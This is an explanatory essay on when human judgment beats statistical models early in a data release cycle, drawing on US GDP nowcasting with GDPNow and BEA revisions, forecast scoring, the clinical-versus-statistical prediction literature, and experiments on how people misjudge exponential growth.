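# When Expert Judgment Beats Statistical Models Early in a Data Release Cycle

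## How data arrive in stages, and how models and people fill the gaps

Many statistics are released in stages. Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, first appears as a provisional estimate and is then revised, sometimes for years. Anyone who needs the figure sooner has to forecast it from partial data, generally using either a model or judgment. A model-based forecast comes from a fixed statistical or mechanistic procedure, with no manual adjustment. In a judgmental forecast, a person chooses the final number, whether or not they consulted models first.

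Expert judgment plausibly has its best chance of beating a statistical model early on, when the model has few numbers to work with and a person can still read the news. The advantage should shrink as more data arrive. The evidence for this hypothesis from economics, epidemiology and elections is mixed: some records support it, some show no difference and some go the other way. Whether it holds depends a good deal on what "early" means and on which version of the data counts as the truth, and both depend on how the data are released.

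### One quarter of US GDP

The release cycle of a statistic is the sequence of publications about one period, from the first partial indicators to the last revision. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the government agency that compiles US GDP, runs the official part of the GDP cycle. Its most complete sources, such as tax records, take months or years to arrive, so it publishes early estimates and revises them as the data come in. It releases an "advance" estimate about 30 days after the quarter ends, a second at 60 days, a third at 90, an update every fall, and a comprehensive update roughly every five years (BEA, 2026).

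Monthly reports on retail sales, factory shipments, home building and foreign trade start to come out well before the advance estimate. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (the Atlanta Fed), one of the US central bank's regional banks, feeds them into a statistical model called GDPNow. The model produces a nowcast, an estimate of the present or very recent past made before the official figure is published. Two Newsquawk market-news items, *Atlanta Fed GDPnow (Q3)* and *Atlanta Fed GDP Now (Q3 2026)* (2026), cover GDPNow's first weeks for the third quarter of 2026 (July to September). The October readings come from the bank's own feed (Atlanta Fed, 2026), and the official figures come from BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) and *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

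| Date in 2026 | Figure | Third-quarter growth, annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | GDPNow | 6.2% (5.0% one update before) |
| Mid-August | GDPNow | 4.0% (4.3% one update before) |
| 1 October | GDPNow | 3.7% |
| 28 October | GDPNow, final | 3.3% |
| 29 October | BEA, advance estimate | 3.4% |
| 25 November | BEA, second estimate | 4.3% |

These are annual rates, so growth of 3.4% means output rose about 0.8% during the quarter. One of the two August updates in the table raised the nowcast by 1.2 percentage points, and the other lowered it by 0.3. No October update moved it by more than 0.1 points, often because new figures offset each other. On 15 October, for example, new retail figures raised the estimate for consumer spending growth from 3.4% to 3.6%, but new inventory figures lowered another component, and the overall nowcast stayed at 3.6%.

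The November revision was 0.9 percentage point and came mostly from investment and consumer spending. It was large compared with the average revision between the advance and second estimates, which BEA (2023) puts at 0.5 point, ignoring sign. But BEA (2021) gives a standard deviation of 0.63 point for the same step, so if revisions follow a bell curve centered on zero, one of 0.9 point or more in either direction should occur about once in six or seven quarters. The figure can also change after a second estimate that matches the first. For the second quarter of 2026, the advance and second estimates were both 1.5%, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), but the third estimate, in BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), was 2.2%. The average revision from the advance estimate to the latest available one is 1.2 points.

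A vintage is the data as they stood on a given date. Vintages matter when comparing people with models, partly because a forecast's score depends on which vintage is the target. GDPNow's final nowcast missed the advance estimate by 0.1 point and the second estimate by a full point, so the same forecast looks excellent against one and poor against the other. Jansen and de Winter (2016), in *Improving model-based near-term GDP forecasts by subjective forecasts*, scored forecasts for the G7 countries against early releases, arguing that neither analysts nor models can foresee the later benchmark revisions. That seems right for comparing forecasters, although a central bank may care more about what the economy actually did.

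The other is the choice of inputs. A researcher who tests a model on today's revised data is using numbers that nobody had at the time, while the archived human forecasts were based on the faulty early figures. Jansen and de Winter therefore rebuilt the data as they had stood in each month of 1999–2013. Without that precaution, a model's record will tend to look too good, and the bias may well be greatest early in the cycle, when the most revision is still to come.

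### Filling the ragged edge by formula

Because each monthly report has its own delay, the series in a data set end on different dates. In the first week of September 2025, a forecaster had official GDP through June, construction spending and foreign trade through July, and a survey of manufacturers through August. Econometricians call this a ragged edge. A regression needs a complete row of data, so the gaps have to be filled.

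GDPNow splits GDP into 13 components and forecasts most of them in two ways. The first is a bridge equation, which links a quarterly component to the monthly data that BEA will later use to estimate it. Patrick Higgins, the Atlanta Fed economist who introduced the model in a 2014 paper, works through an example in later slides, Higgins (2025), in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*. For business investment in structures, leaving out mines and wells, the equation is

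$$g = 0.95 + 0.97\,m$$

where *m* is the quarter's growth in construction spending from the monthly reports and *g* is the growth of the GDP component. If the monthly data matched the component perfectly, the two numbers would be 0 and 1. In early October 2025 only July's construction figure was out. GDPNow filled in August and September with forecasts from a small auxiliary model of general economic momentum, which made *m* an annual rate of −6.8%, and hence *g* = −5.6%. Adding mines and wells brought the bridge forecast for all business structures to −6.3%.

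The second forecast comes from a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predict each GDP component from past quarters of all of them, without using the monthly reports. It put structures at −1.7%. GDPNow averages the two forecasts with weights estimated from past accuracy. The bridge forecast got a weight of 0.875 and the quarterly one 0.125, for a final figure of −5.8%. The weights shift as the quarter goes on. On 31 July, when the nowcast began, the bridge forecast for structures had a weight of only 0.21. For goods exports and imports, the bridge forecast's weight rose from 0.12 to 1.00 over the same nine weeks. So the early GDPNow figure is largely an extrapolation from past quarters, and a forecaster who beats it in the first week has beaten a much simpler model than the one used in the last week. Higgins suggests that building GDP up from its parts probably becomes more useful,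 relative to other approaches, as the release gets closer.

A dynamic factor model deals with the gaps differently. It treats the many monthly series as noisy reflections of one or a few hidden common movements, the factors. Cascaldi-Garcia, Luciani and Modugno (2023), in *Lessons from Nowcasting GDP across the World*, find that most successful applications use a single factor, in which case the model comes down to

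$$x_{i,t} = \lambda_i f_t + e_{i,t}, \qquad f_t = a f_{t-1} + u_t$$

Here *x* is the value of series *i* in month *t*, *f* is the factor, λ measures how strongly the series moves with the factor, *a* is the share of last month's factor that carries over, and *e* and *u* are unexplained remainders. In the full version, *e* can also persist from month to month. Another equation links the factor to GDP growth.

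The Kalman filter estimates the factor step by step. It carries last month's estimate forward, predicts what each series should show, and compares those predictions with the figures released so far. Suppose last month's estimate was 1.0 and *a* is 0.5, so the prediction for this month is 0.5. A series with λ = 1 then comes in at 0.9, a surprise of 0.4. If the filter gives that series a weight of a quarter, the estimate rises by 0.1, to 0.6. The filter gives more weight to series that have tracked the factor more closely. It can handle a ragged edge because a series with no figure yet produces no surprise and so doesn't change the estimate.

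Since a factor model forecasts every series, its users can trace each change in the nowcast to the unexpected part of a particular release, which Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues consider its main advantage over bridge equations. The two designs can disagree about whether the same news should raise or lower the nowcast. In September 2025, a trade report showed a surge in imports. Imports usually rise when the economy is strong, so the New York Fed's factor model raised its nowcast a little. But the GDP accounts subtract imports, and GDPNow's estimate of the contribution of net exports fell from 0.69 point to below 0.3. A result from comparing judgment with one model may therefore not hold for another.

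Delays and corrections of this kind are common outside economics. During an epidemic, counts of cases or deaths are too low for the most recent days because reports take days or weeks to reach the health authority, and the counts rise in later vintages. Election polls are sparse months before the vote and plentiful in the last weeks, and the result is known only after the votes are counted. Developers usually release a new AI model with scores they chose and measured themselves. Outside evaluators add results, and sometimes corrections, over the following weeks or months.

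### Three meanings of "early"

People use "early" for three different situations, and evidence about one of them need not apply to the others.

- **Few releases.** Little of the data about the current period has come out. GDPNow on 31 July 2025 was in this position, though it had decades of past quarters to learn from.
- **Short history.** There are few past periods on which to estimate anything. The counts for a new disease may arrive promptly every day, and there is still no earlier wave to compare them with.
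- **Long horizon.** The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the publication or event that settles it. A forecast of next year's inflation has a long horizon even where the data are complete and go back fifty years.

A structural break, a change in the process that produces the data, can leave a model with little useful history even when its data go back many years. Something like this happened to GDPNow's auxiliary model in the pandemic, when older quarters became a worse guide. The coefficient that determines how much of the latest month's momentum carries into the next month fell from 0.39 in March 2020 to 0.22 by October 2025.

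"Early" can mean that few data are available or that the forecast horizon is long, and in practice the two are hard to separate. Between 90 and ten days before a GDP release, more data arrive and the horizon shortens. A study that finds judgment more accurate than models at 90 days but only as accurate at ten therefore cannot show which change was responsible.

The age of the human forecasts also complicates the comparison. The survey firm Consensus Economics publishes its quarterly GDP forecasts in the last month of each quarter, while the factor model that Jansen and de Winter compare with them gets new data every month. By the second month of the next quarter, the survey figure is two months old. If the model becomes more accurate relative to the survey over those months, part of the reason may be that nobody has surveyed the analysts again.

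### How much of a judgmental forecast is judgment

Researchers get most human GDP forecasts from surveys. The Blue Chip survey collects about 50 forecasts a month, the *Wall Street Journal* survey about 70, and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Philadelphia Fed runs, 40 to 45 a quarter. Researchers generally use the mean or median, known as the consensus forecast. Individual errors partly cancel out in the consensus, which gives it an advantage over a typical individual forecast that does not come from judgment itself.

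The members use models as well as intuition. In a special survey in 2013, 18 of 21 respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters said that a statistical model featured prominently in their current-quarter projections. An Atlanta Fed article reports this figure and also tests for judgment by counting round numbers. If forecasts came straight from a formula, their first decimal should be a 0 or a 5 about one time in five. Among 2,390 *Wall Street Journal* forecasts made about three weeks before the release, the share was almost 40%, compared with 18% for the published growth figures and 15% for GDPNow. The round forecasts missed by 0.786 point on average and the others by 0.743, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

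This is decent evidence that people adjust or round their models' output. It is weaker evidence that judgment does no harm, since a person can use plenty of judgment and still write 2.7, or run a pure model and round the answer. Three weeks before the release, most of the data are in, so the test has little bearing on the early part of the cycle.

In a 2009 study that Jansen and de Winter cite, participants in the European Central Bank's survey described about 40% of their short-term GDP forecasts as judgment-based. These are self-reports, and two forecasters with the same habits might answer differently. Together with the American survey, they suggest that tests of "judgment against model" usually compare forecasts that combine models with human judgment to forecasts from one model alone.

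People mostly add soft information, which is relevant knowledge outside the model's data set, such as news, announced policy and private contacts. In early 2021, for example, Congress had passed payments to households, and forecasters could see that incomes were about to jump. GDPNow could not account for this until the income figures came out, according to slides for *The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model during the pandemic*, a 2021 TABE webinar for Canadian business economists.

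Models also depend on human choices. People chose which series GDPNow uses, and the Atlanta Fed's staff later dropped most quarters of 2020 from some of the regressions, as they explain in the notes that open with Atlanta Fed's *Adjustments for Gold Imports and Exports in Standard GDPNow Model* (2025). GDPNow still counts as a model rather than expert judgment because of a rule about when staff can change it. Under the policy in Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026), the code for a quarter stays fixed from the first nowcast until the advance estimate is out, and staff hold improvements until the next quarter.

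Even the official figure that forecasters try to predict involves some judgment. In its first estimate for the first quarter of 2025, BEA adjusted the inventory data by hand to allow for a surge in imports, notably of drugs. GDPNow's procedure for anticipating revisions had no such adjustment. In June the procedure put that quarter's inventory change at $97 billion, while BEA's figure was $160 billion.

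### Scoring the forecasts

The simplest measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average size of the misses without regard to sign. From mid-2014 to 2019 it was 0.51 point for the last GDPNow forecast of each quarter and 0.52 for the last Blue Chip consensus. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large misses count for more:

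$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum (\text{forecast} - \text{outcome})^2}$$

Mean absolute error and RMSE can rank forecasters in opposite order. Suppose one forecaster misses by 0.5 point in each of four quarters, and another misses by 0.1 in three quarters and by 1.5 in the fourth. The first has a mean absolute error and an RMSE of 0.5. The second has a lower mean absolute error, 0.45, but a much higher RMSE, about 0.75. A single crisis quarter can therefore determine which forecaster has the lower RMSE, and an advantage for judgment that shows up only in RMSE may come from one or two episodes.

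Forecasts of whether something will happen need a different score, because the forecaster gives a probability and the outcome is yes or no. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over all the questions. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, a useful benchmark. Nowcasters who publish a full probability distribution for GDP growth often prefer a logarithmic score, as O'Keeffe and Petrova do at the New York Fed. A forecast does better on this score the more probability it gave to the value that occurred, and the score penalizes misplaced confidence more severely than the Brier score does.

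## Why sparse data could favour judgment, and when the advantage should end

There are four fairly separate reasons to expect a person to beat a model while data are sparse. The person has prior knowledge, which matters most when there are few data. A flexible model fitted to a few points will tend to fit the noise as well as the pattern. People also have soft information, and they may notice a structural break before any published figure reflects it. Each of these advantages can fail to appear, and some should last longer than others.

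### Four possible sources of an early advantage

Take prior knowledge first. Suppose a forecaster has an initial estimate of some average and trusts it as much as four observations. After *n* actual observations, the standard rule for updating beliefs gives

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{4 \times \text{prior} + n \times \text{mean of the data}}{4 + n}$$

After two observations the prior still has two-thirds of the weight, and after 16 it has a fifth. People seem to start from useful priors. In *Homo Heuristicus*, a survey of research on simple decision rules, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) note that people generalize so well from few observations that psychologists often call their performance optimal. But a bad prior also does the most damage early, when there are the fewest data to correct it. A statistician can also build a prior into a model, and GDPNow does something similar when it relies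 on past quarters in the first weeks of each forecast. If the model already has a sensible starting point, this reason for preferring judgment is much weaker.

The trouble with flexible models comes from how prediction error breaks down:

$$\text{total error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

When one type of model is fitted to many samples from the same process, bias is the gap between the average fitted curve and the truth, variance is how much the curves differ from sample to sample, and noise is the part that nobody can predict. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted polynomials, curves that can bend more often the higher their degree, to samples of 30 days from London's daily temperatures in 2000. Higher degrees fitted the 30 days better, but predictions of new observations were best at degree 4 and got worse beyond it. They then repeated the test for an invented place whose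 true temperature curve had degree 3. With 30 days of data, a degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 curve, even though the degree-2 curve could never match the truth, however many days it was fitted to, and the degree-10 curve could.

A person who expects temperatures to rise and fall once a year has the same protection against fitting noise. This works only if the person is steadier than the model, and people are often inconsistent. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1970 study in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 11 scales of a personality test. Goldberg fitted a regression to each clinician's answers. On new cases, the regressions were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they modelled, and the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians were inconsistent.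 Judgment therefore has variance of its own, and a simpler model may fix the flexible model's problem without human judgment.

Soft information, such as news of the 2021 payments to American households, should be most useful before the official data reflect it. But people may give what they know the wrong weight. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1943 test that compared college counselors' predictions of freshmen's grades with those of an equation. The equation used only an aptitude score and the high school record. The counselors had both of those, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

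Recognizing a break could give judgment a more lasting advantage, since a model may keep using outdated relations even after plenty of new figures have arrived. Kahneman and Klein consider it one sign of genuine expertise to notice that a situation is anomalous. But it is easier to tell that something has changed than to tell by how much, and a forecaster who sees breaks that aren't there will do worse than one who never looks for them.

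### Where the model overtakes judgment

A small calculation shows how these reasons lead to a crossover. The numbers are invented. Suppose that judgmental forecasts of growth have an error variance of 2.25 throughout the release cycle, which for unbiased forecasts means an RMSE of 1.5 percentage points. Let the model's error variance after *n* releases be

$$0.5 + \frac{8}{n}$$

The 0.5 is what the model would get wrong even with unlimited data, and the 8/*n* comes from having too few. At *n* = 2 the model's variance is 4.5, so judgment wins easily. At *n* = 8 it is 1.5 and the model wins. The two are equal when

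$$0.5 + \frac{8}{n} = 2.25, \qquad n = \frac{8}{1.75} \approx 4.6$$

So judgment still has the lower variance after the fourth release (2.25 against the model's 2.5), but not after the fifth, when the model's variance falls to 2.1. More generally, if judgment has variance *J* and the model has variance *a* + *b*/*n* after *n* releases, the two are equal when *n* = *b*/(*J* − *a*). This point comes later if the model needs more data (a larger *b*) or if judgment is better (a smaller *J*). If *J* is no greater than *a*, the model never catches up.

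Assuming that the forecasters' variance stays constant is harsh, since they read the releases too. If their variance is instead 1.25 + 2/*n*, it is again 2.25 after two releases but then falls, which delays the crossing until the eighth release. If more data could eventually lower their variance to the model's floor of 0.5, and they started out ahead, there would be no crossing.

A break also moves the crossing. If it leaves the model with a constant bias of one point, for example, the model's mean squared error rises by 1.

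| Releases | Judgment, fixed | Judgment that learns | Model | Model after a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 5.50 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 1.65 | 2.10 | 3.10 |
| 8 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 11 | 2.25 | 1.43 | 1.23 | 2.23 |
| 16 | 2.25 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Against fixed judgment, the model now takes the lead only at the eleventh release. A break that added 1.75 or more, equivalent to a bias of about 1.3 points, would keep the model behind until someone re-estimated it. These results assume that the break doesn't affect the forecasters' accuracy. If it adds the same amount to their errors, the model takes the lead at the same release as it would have without the break. A break therefore favors judgment only to the extent that it adds more to the model's errors than to the forecasters'.

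Real releases are unequal and overlap in what they reveal, so an actual error curve would fall in uneven steps, but the general shape is well established. Gigerenzer and Brighton note that the learning curves of two methods can cross, so that which method is better depends on the sample size. Averaging accuracy over a whole release cycle can hide such a crossing. Judgment can still be worth keeping after the crossing, because an average of two forecasts can be more accurate than the better one alone.

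### Broken legs

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a fact that should override a formula. As Recht (2025) retells it in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, a table of past behavior shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table has no entry for broken legs, and anyone who knows about his should cut the probability to nearly zero.

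Meehl accepted that people can spot such facts, but worried that they see them too often. He argued that if a clinician says a case is different, someone should check how often the clinician has been right when saying so, and ignore the claim if the table has the better record.

The Brier score shows how demanding that check is. On average, a wrong probability worsens the score by the square of its distance from the right one. Moving Glotz from 90% to zero improves the expected score by 0.81 if his leg really is broken and worsens it by the same amount if it is fine, so overriding the table helps only when more than half of the reported broken legs are real. Suppose Glotz has a broken leg on one Friday in 100. A friend who catches every case but also imagines one on two other Fridays in 100 would do better to stick to the table.

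Statistical formulas have usually predicted at least as well as people. Grove and Meehl report that the statistical method did at least as well in every one of the roughly 20 comparisons available by 1954. Grove later led a review of 136 studies of health and human behavior. In its final count, which Kahneman and Klein report, mechanical prediction was more accurate in 63 studies and clinicians were more accurate in eight, while 65 showed no real difference. A method counted as more accurate only if its lead was at least about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. The formula never had more data than the clinician, and in most studies it had less. Grove and Meehl attributed the clinicians' eight wins to chance and to this extra information, and found that neither training nor experience made much difference.

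Newer reviews have more mixed results. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies with 45,673 judgments of whether people would offend, and found that the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better. In medicine, however, *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) found 124 usable comparisons of how well doctors and models rank patients by risk. Doctors did better in 35, models did better in 31, and 58 showed no significant difference. The models' probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies in the four studies that compared them. Because 39 of the 41 studies in the review had a high risk of bias, this is only weak evidence that doctors and models rank patients equally well, but it does make Grove and Meehl's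 nearly unanimous findings look less universal.

How far this applies to the start of a release cycle depends on why formulas win. Recht argues that they win almost by definition when the future resembles the past and forecasts are judged by their average score. Cases that look identical in the recorded data must all get the same forecast, and the probability with the best average Brier score is the share of those cases in which the event happens. A table of past rates estimates that share directly, and a clinician can at best match it.

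With few past cases, though, the table's rates are rough estimates. If the true rate is 50%, a rate computed from four cases will typically be off by 25 percentage points, and one from 100 cases by five. A forecaster whose hunches are typically off by 20 points would beat a table built on six cases and lose to one built on seven. So Recht's argument is compatible with an early advantage for judgment where the history is short. It gives less support for that advantage where everything is new, because, as he notes, neither the clinician nor the table can predict outcomes completely unlike past experience.

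### Whether a novel event allows reliable intuition

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions within moments. Yet they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what follows, and the expert must have practised in it for a long time, with rapid and clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that this kind of expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

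One of their examples closely resembles the start of a release cycle. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that infants were developing dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how. When researchers asked about particular cases, the nurses identified a set of cues, some missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. But the nurses had seen many sick infants and had learned soon afterward which ones were infected, so they were judging a familiar kind of event even though each test result was new.

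A GDP forecaster in an ordinary quarter is in a weaker version of this position. The official figure arrives within weeks, so forecasters can check their predictions directly, but only four times a year, and later revisions make it harder to learn from the results. Someone with 20 years' experience has had 80 such checks, only a few of them in recessions. At the start of a new epidemic, nobody has had any practice with that disease. Kahneman and Klein give the similar example of firefighters facing a skyscraper fire in which the structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Experience with other fires would still help with parts of the problem. Likewise, an epidemiologist who has seen many reporting delays may judge them well but have no special ability to predict when a new disease will peak.

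An expert's confidence is a poor guide to which parts of a job they have mastered. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how they would do, but results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

Feedback also seems to matter in experiments. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated a study in which laypeople had predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm, and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. On three other data sets, the algorithms were more accurate. Their lead was particularly large when participants did not immediately learn whether each answer was right, as is normal early in a novel event. The algorithms also outperformed people who had more facts about each defendant than participants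 had when they tied with the algorithm. This gives the crossover some support, at least where "early" means few facts about the current case.

Novel events are hard for algorithms too. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for building an algorithm include a body of similar past cases and a low chance that changing circumstances will make it obsolete. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes international politics as a field where the relevant facts are hard to quantify and it is unclear which past cases to count as similar, so people usually do the forecasting. But in Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, which Kahneman and Klein cite, experts were no better at long-range prediction than untrained newspaper readers.

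Theory therefore does not settle whether experts or models should forecast better at the start of something new. For a familiar event with few releases so far, theory is clearer and tends to favour the model. Kahneman and Klein argue that algorithms do especially well when cues are weak, because they pick up faint regularities and apply them consistently. The first indicators of a quarter's GDP are weak cues, and a model with data on decades of past quarters can have learned how much weight to give them. Judgment seems more promising when the history is short than in the first weeks of an ordinary quarter.

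### Simplicity as a rival explanation

Even if experts clearly win early on, their expertise might have little to do with it. Gigerenzer and Brighton report tests in which very simple mechanical rules beat regression. One rule, tallying, counts the cues in favor of each option, weighting them equally. Another, take-the-best, checks cues in order of past reliability and uses the first one that separates the options. To guess which of two cities is larger, for instance, it might check whether only one has a major-league soccer team and, if so, pick that city.

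Across 20 data sets on outcomes such as high school dropout rates, regression fitted the known cases best but predicted new ones worst. Take-the-best predicted new cases better and used an average of 2.4 cues, against 7.7 for regression. On the city question, it also beat more elaborate methods, including decision trees, at every sample size tested. Gigerenzer and Brighton attribute such results mainly to lower variance. The rules have little to estimate, so a small or unusual sample cannot distort their predictions much.

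Earlier work suggested that tallying does well when there are at most ten cases per cue, the cues overlap and the outcome is hard to predict. But weighted equations did better than plain sums in Grove's review, which covered many kinds of data. Early in many release cycles, cases are few and cues overlap. An expert who forecasts "about the same as last quarter" may then beat a complicated model for the same reason that take-the-best beats regression, but a spreadsheet could make the same forecast.

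To tell whether experts succeed through insight or simplicity, a researcher needs at least three forecasts made on the same date from the same data vintage: one from the experts, one from a complex model and one from a simple rule. The rule might be the last value or the average of past quarters. The researcher has to choose it before seeing the outcomes, because if a dozen rules are tried, at least one will usually look good afterward. If the experts beat the complex model but only tie with the rule, simplicity is enough to explain their success. If they beat both, they have probably contributed something more, such as soft information or a better prior.

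Two additions would narrow down the source of the experts' advantage further. The researcher could give other experts the same numbers without labels or dates, so that they have no news to draw on. If the advantage disappears, it depended on knowing what the numbers were about. The researcher could also model each expert, as Goldberg's regressions did, to apply that expert's usual weighting of the data without the inconsistency or special exceptions. A meta-analysis by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann supports replacing judges with such models. An expert who beats their own model is correctly using something the model leaves out, perhaps a real broken-leg exception. But Goldberg had test profiles from 861 patients, while a GDP forecaster makes only four first-week forecasts a year, so comparing individual economists with their own models would take decades.

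## Experiments and company records on judgment with few data

Laboratory experiments avoid that wait because a researcher can give the same series to dozens of people and to a statistical method, and collect hundreds of forecasts in an afternoon. The researcher also decides what the participants know, so the experiment can separate the effect of soft information from that of skill with numbers.

### Knowing the business and knowing the methods

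Sanders and Ritzman (1992), in *The need for contextual and technical knowledge in judgmental forecasting*, separated the effects of these two kinds of knowledge using 22 real time series. Their business practitioners knew the industry and its products but had no training in forecasting techniques. Their students knew nothing about the business and had one of two levels of technical training. The practitioners forecast better in almost every comparison, and technical training helped little. The practitioners also had experience forecasting in their industry, so their advantage may not have come entirely from product knowledge.

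The practitioners' accuracy relative to statistical methods depended on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a series divided by its mean. All forecasts got worse as it rose, but the practitioners' forecasts worsened less than the statistical ones. This is some indirect support for the idea that judgment has an early advantage, because noise makes a statistical estimate less precise in much the same way as scarce data does. For example, doubling the noise reduces the precision of an average as much as discarding three quarters of the data.

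Artificial series gave a different result. *Accuracy of judgmental forecasts* (Sanders, 1992) found that judgment was less accurate and more biased than statistical methods overall. Judgment showed signs of helping only when people revised statistical forecasts for some of the low-noise series, particularly where the method had been applied "blindly", without anyone checking whether it suited the data. The source of the noise can explain the difference. Noise in an artificial series comes from a random number generator, so nobody can know anything about it. A change in real sales may come from a promotion or a lost customer, which a practitioner may know about. Judgment therefore seems to have an advantage on variable data only when people know what causes the variation.

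*On Knowing When to Switch from Quantitative to Judgemental Forecasts* (Sanders and Ritzman, 1991), an earlier paper on real business series, similarly found that people were better at estimating the start, size and duration of temporary changes, while statistical methods were better when the pattern stayed constant. A simple rule for switching from the statistical method to a person's judgment reduced forecast error significantly, which suggests that forecasters can sometimes recognize in advance when judgment will help.

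### Seeing patterns, anchoring and damping

Without soft information, people have to rely on the numbers and tend to see patterns that aren't there. Three random values form a steady rise or fall one time in three, while six do so one time in 360. A forecaster who trusts every apparent trend will therefore be wrong most often when the series is short.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) reviews experiments in which people changed statistical forecasts despite having no extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in the noise. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, people kept doing this even though a display showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Changes that accounted for a known event, such as a coming promotion, were likely to help if the information was reliable and noise did not hide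 the event's effect.

Anchoring is a different error, in which a forecaster starts from the latest value and does not move far enough from it. Suppose a product's monthly sales vary at random around 100 and last month's figure was 120. The best forecast is 100, but someone anchored on the last figure might say 115. The mistake is fairly easy to spot with many past months of data, but with only three the forecaster can hardly tell whether 120 is a fluke or a new level, and staying close to it may even be sensible. In the companies that Fildes and colleagues observed, planners paid most attention to the latest movement in sales and often treated the change between the last two periods as the trend.

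People also damp trends, forecasting a smaller rise or fall than the past values imply. The experiments in the same review showed more damping of falling series than of rising ones, as if people expected a fall to reverse. But this may depend on the task. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends in scatterplots, and their extrapolations of straight lines were precise and largely unbiased. Damping can also be good practice, since a slope estimated from four points is partly noise and most growth eventually slows. It does serious harm when growth compounds and has not yet started to slow.

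### Underestimating exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in each period. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave Swiss students an example in late March 2020. A country has 974 cases of a disease, and the number grows by 26% a day. How many people will be infected in 30 days? The answer is

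$$974 \times 1.26^{30} \approx 999{,}000$$

The count grows roughly tenfold every ten days, reaching about 9,800 after 10 days, 99,000 after 20 and 999,000 after 30. Someone who assumed that the first day's increase of 253 cases would repeat every day would get about 8,600 after 30 days. The median answer was 15,000, which corresponds to growth of 9.5% a day, and 90% of the students who saw this version of the question answered too low.

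The students were not supposed to use calculators, so the experiment measured intuition, not what a professional could do with a spreadsheet. The wording also mattered a great deal. Other students were told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate, and their median answer was 256,000. When asked how long it would take to reach a million cases, students gave a median answer of 30 days, which is correct. Forecasters who must rely on intuition may therefore do better if they predict the date of a milestone instead of the level on a given date.

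The classic experiment on this bias is by Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975). If a series follows

$$y = e^{bx}$$

it grows by a factor of $e^{b}$ at each step. People continued such series as though the factor were

$$\alpha e^{\beta b}$$

where α was 1 or slightly more and β was typically below 0.2. They applied a constant growth factor, as they should, but took account of less than a fifth of the exponent. The median Swiss answer corresponds to about two fifths, perhaps because those students were told the growth rate and did not have to infer it.

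One follow-up comes close to a direct test of whether people do better with fewer data. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, showed 128 psychology students the same growth curves as three, five or seven numbers. One curve appeared as 3, 20, 148 to some students and as 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148 to others. Students had 20 seconds to predict the value the series would reach after another period as long as the one shown. The table compares typical answers for this curve, calculated from lines the researchers fitted to the responses, with extrapolations from the simplest polynomial through the same points.

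| Numbers shown | Typical answer | Polynomial | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 780 | 737 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 440 | 2,625 | 8,100 |
| 7 | 320 | 4,035 | 8,100 |

The students' estimates got worse as they saw more numbers, while the polynomial's improved. The two were about level at three points, and the students were far behind at seven. That resembles the predicted crossover, but it's weak evidence for early judgment, since the typical answer at three points was still less than a tenth of the correct value. Students who saw fewer numbers didn't perceive the growth any better. The estimates of β were close to zero in every group, and the students who saw three numbers were just more willing to write down a large one. An exponential curve fits the same three points almost exactly and gives 8,100. It needed hardly any data because it had the right form and the series had no noise. The polynomial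 had the wrong form and was poor even with seven points.

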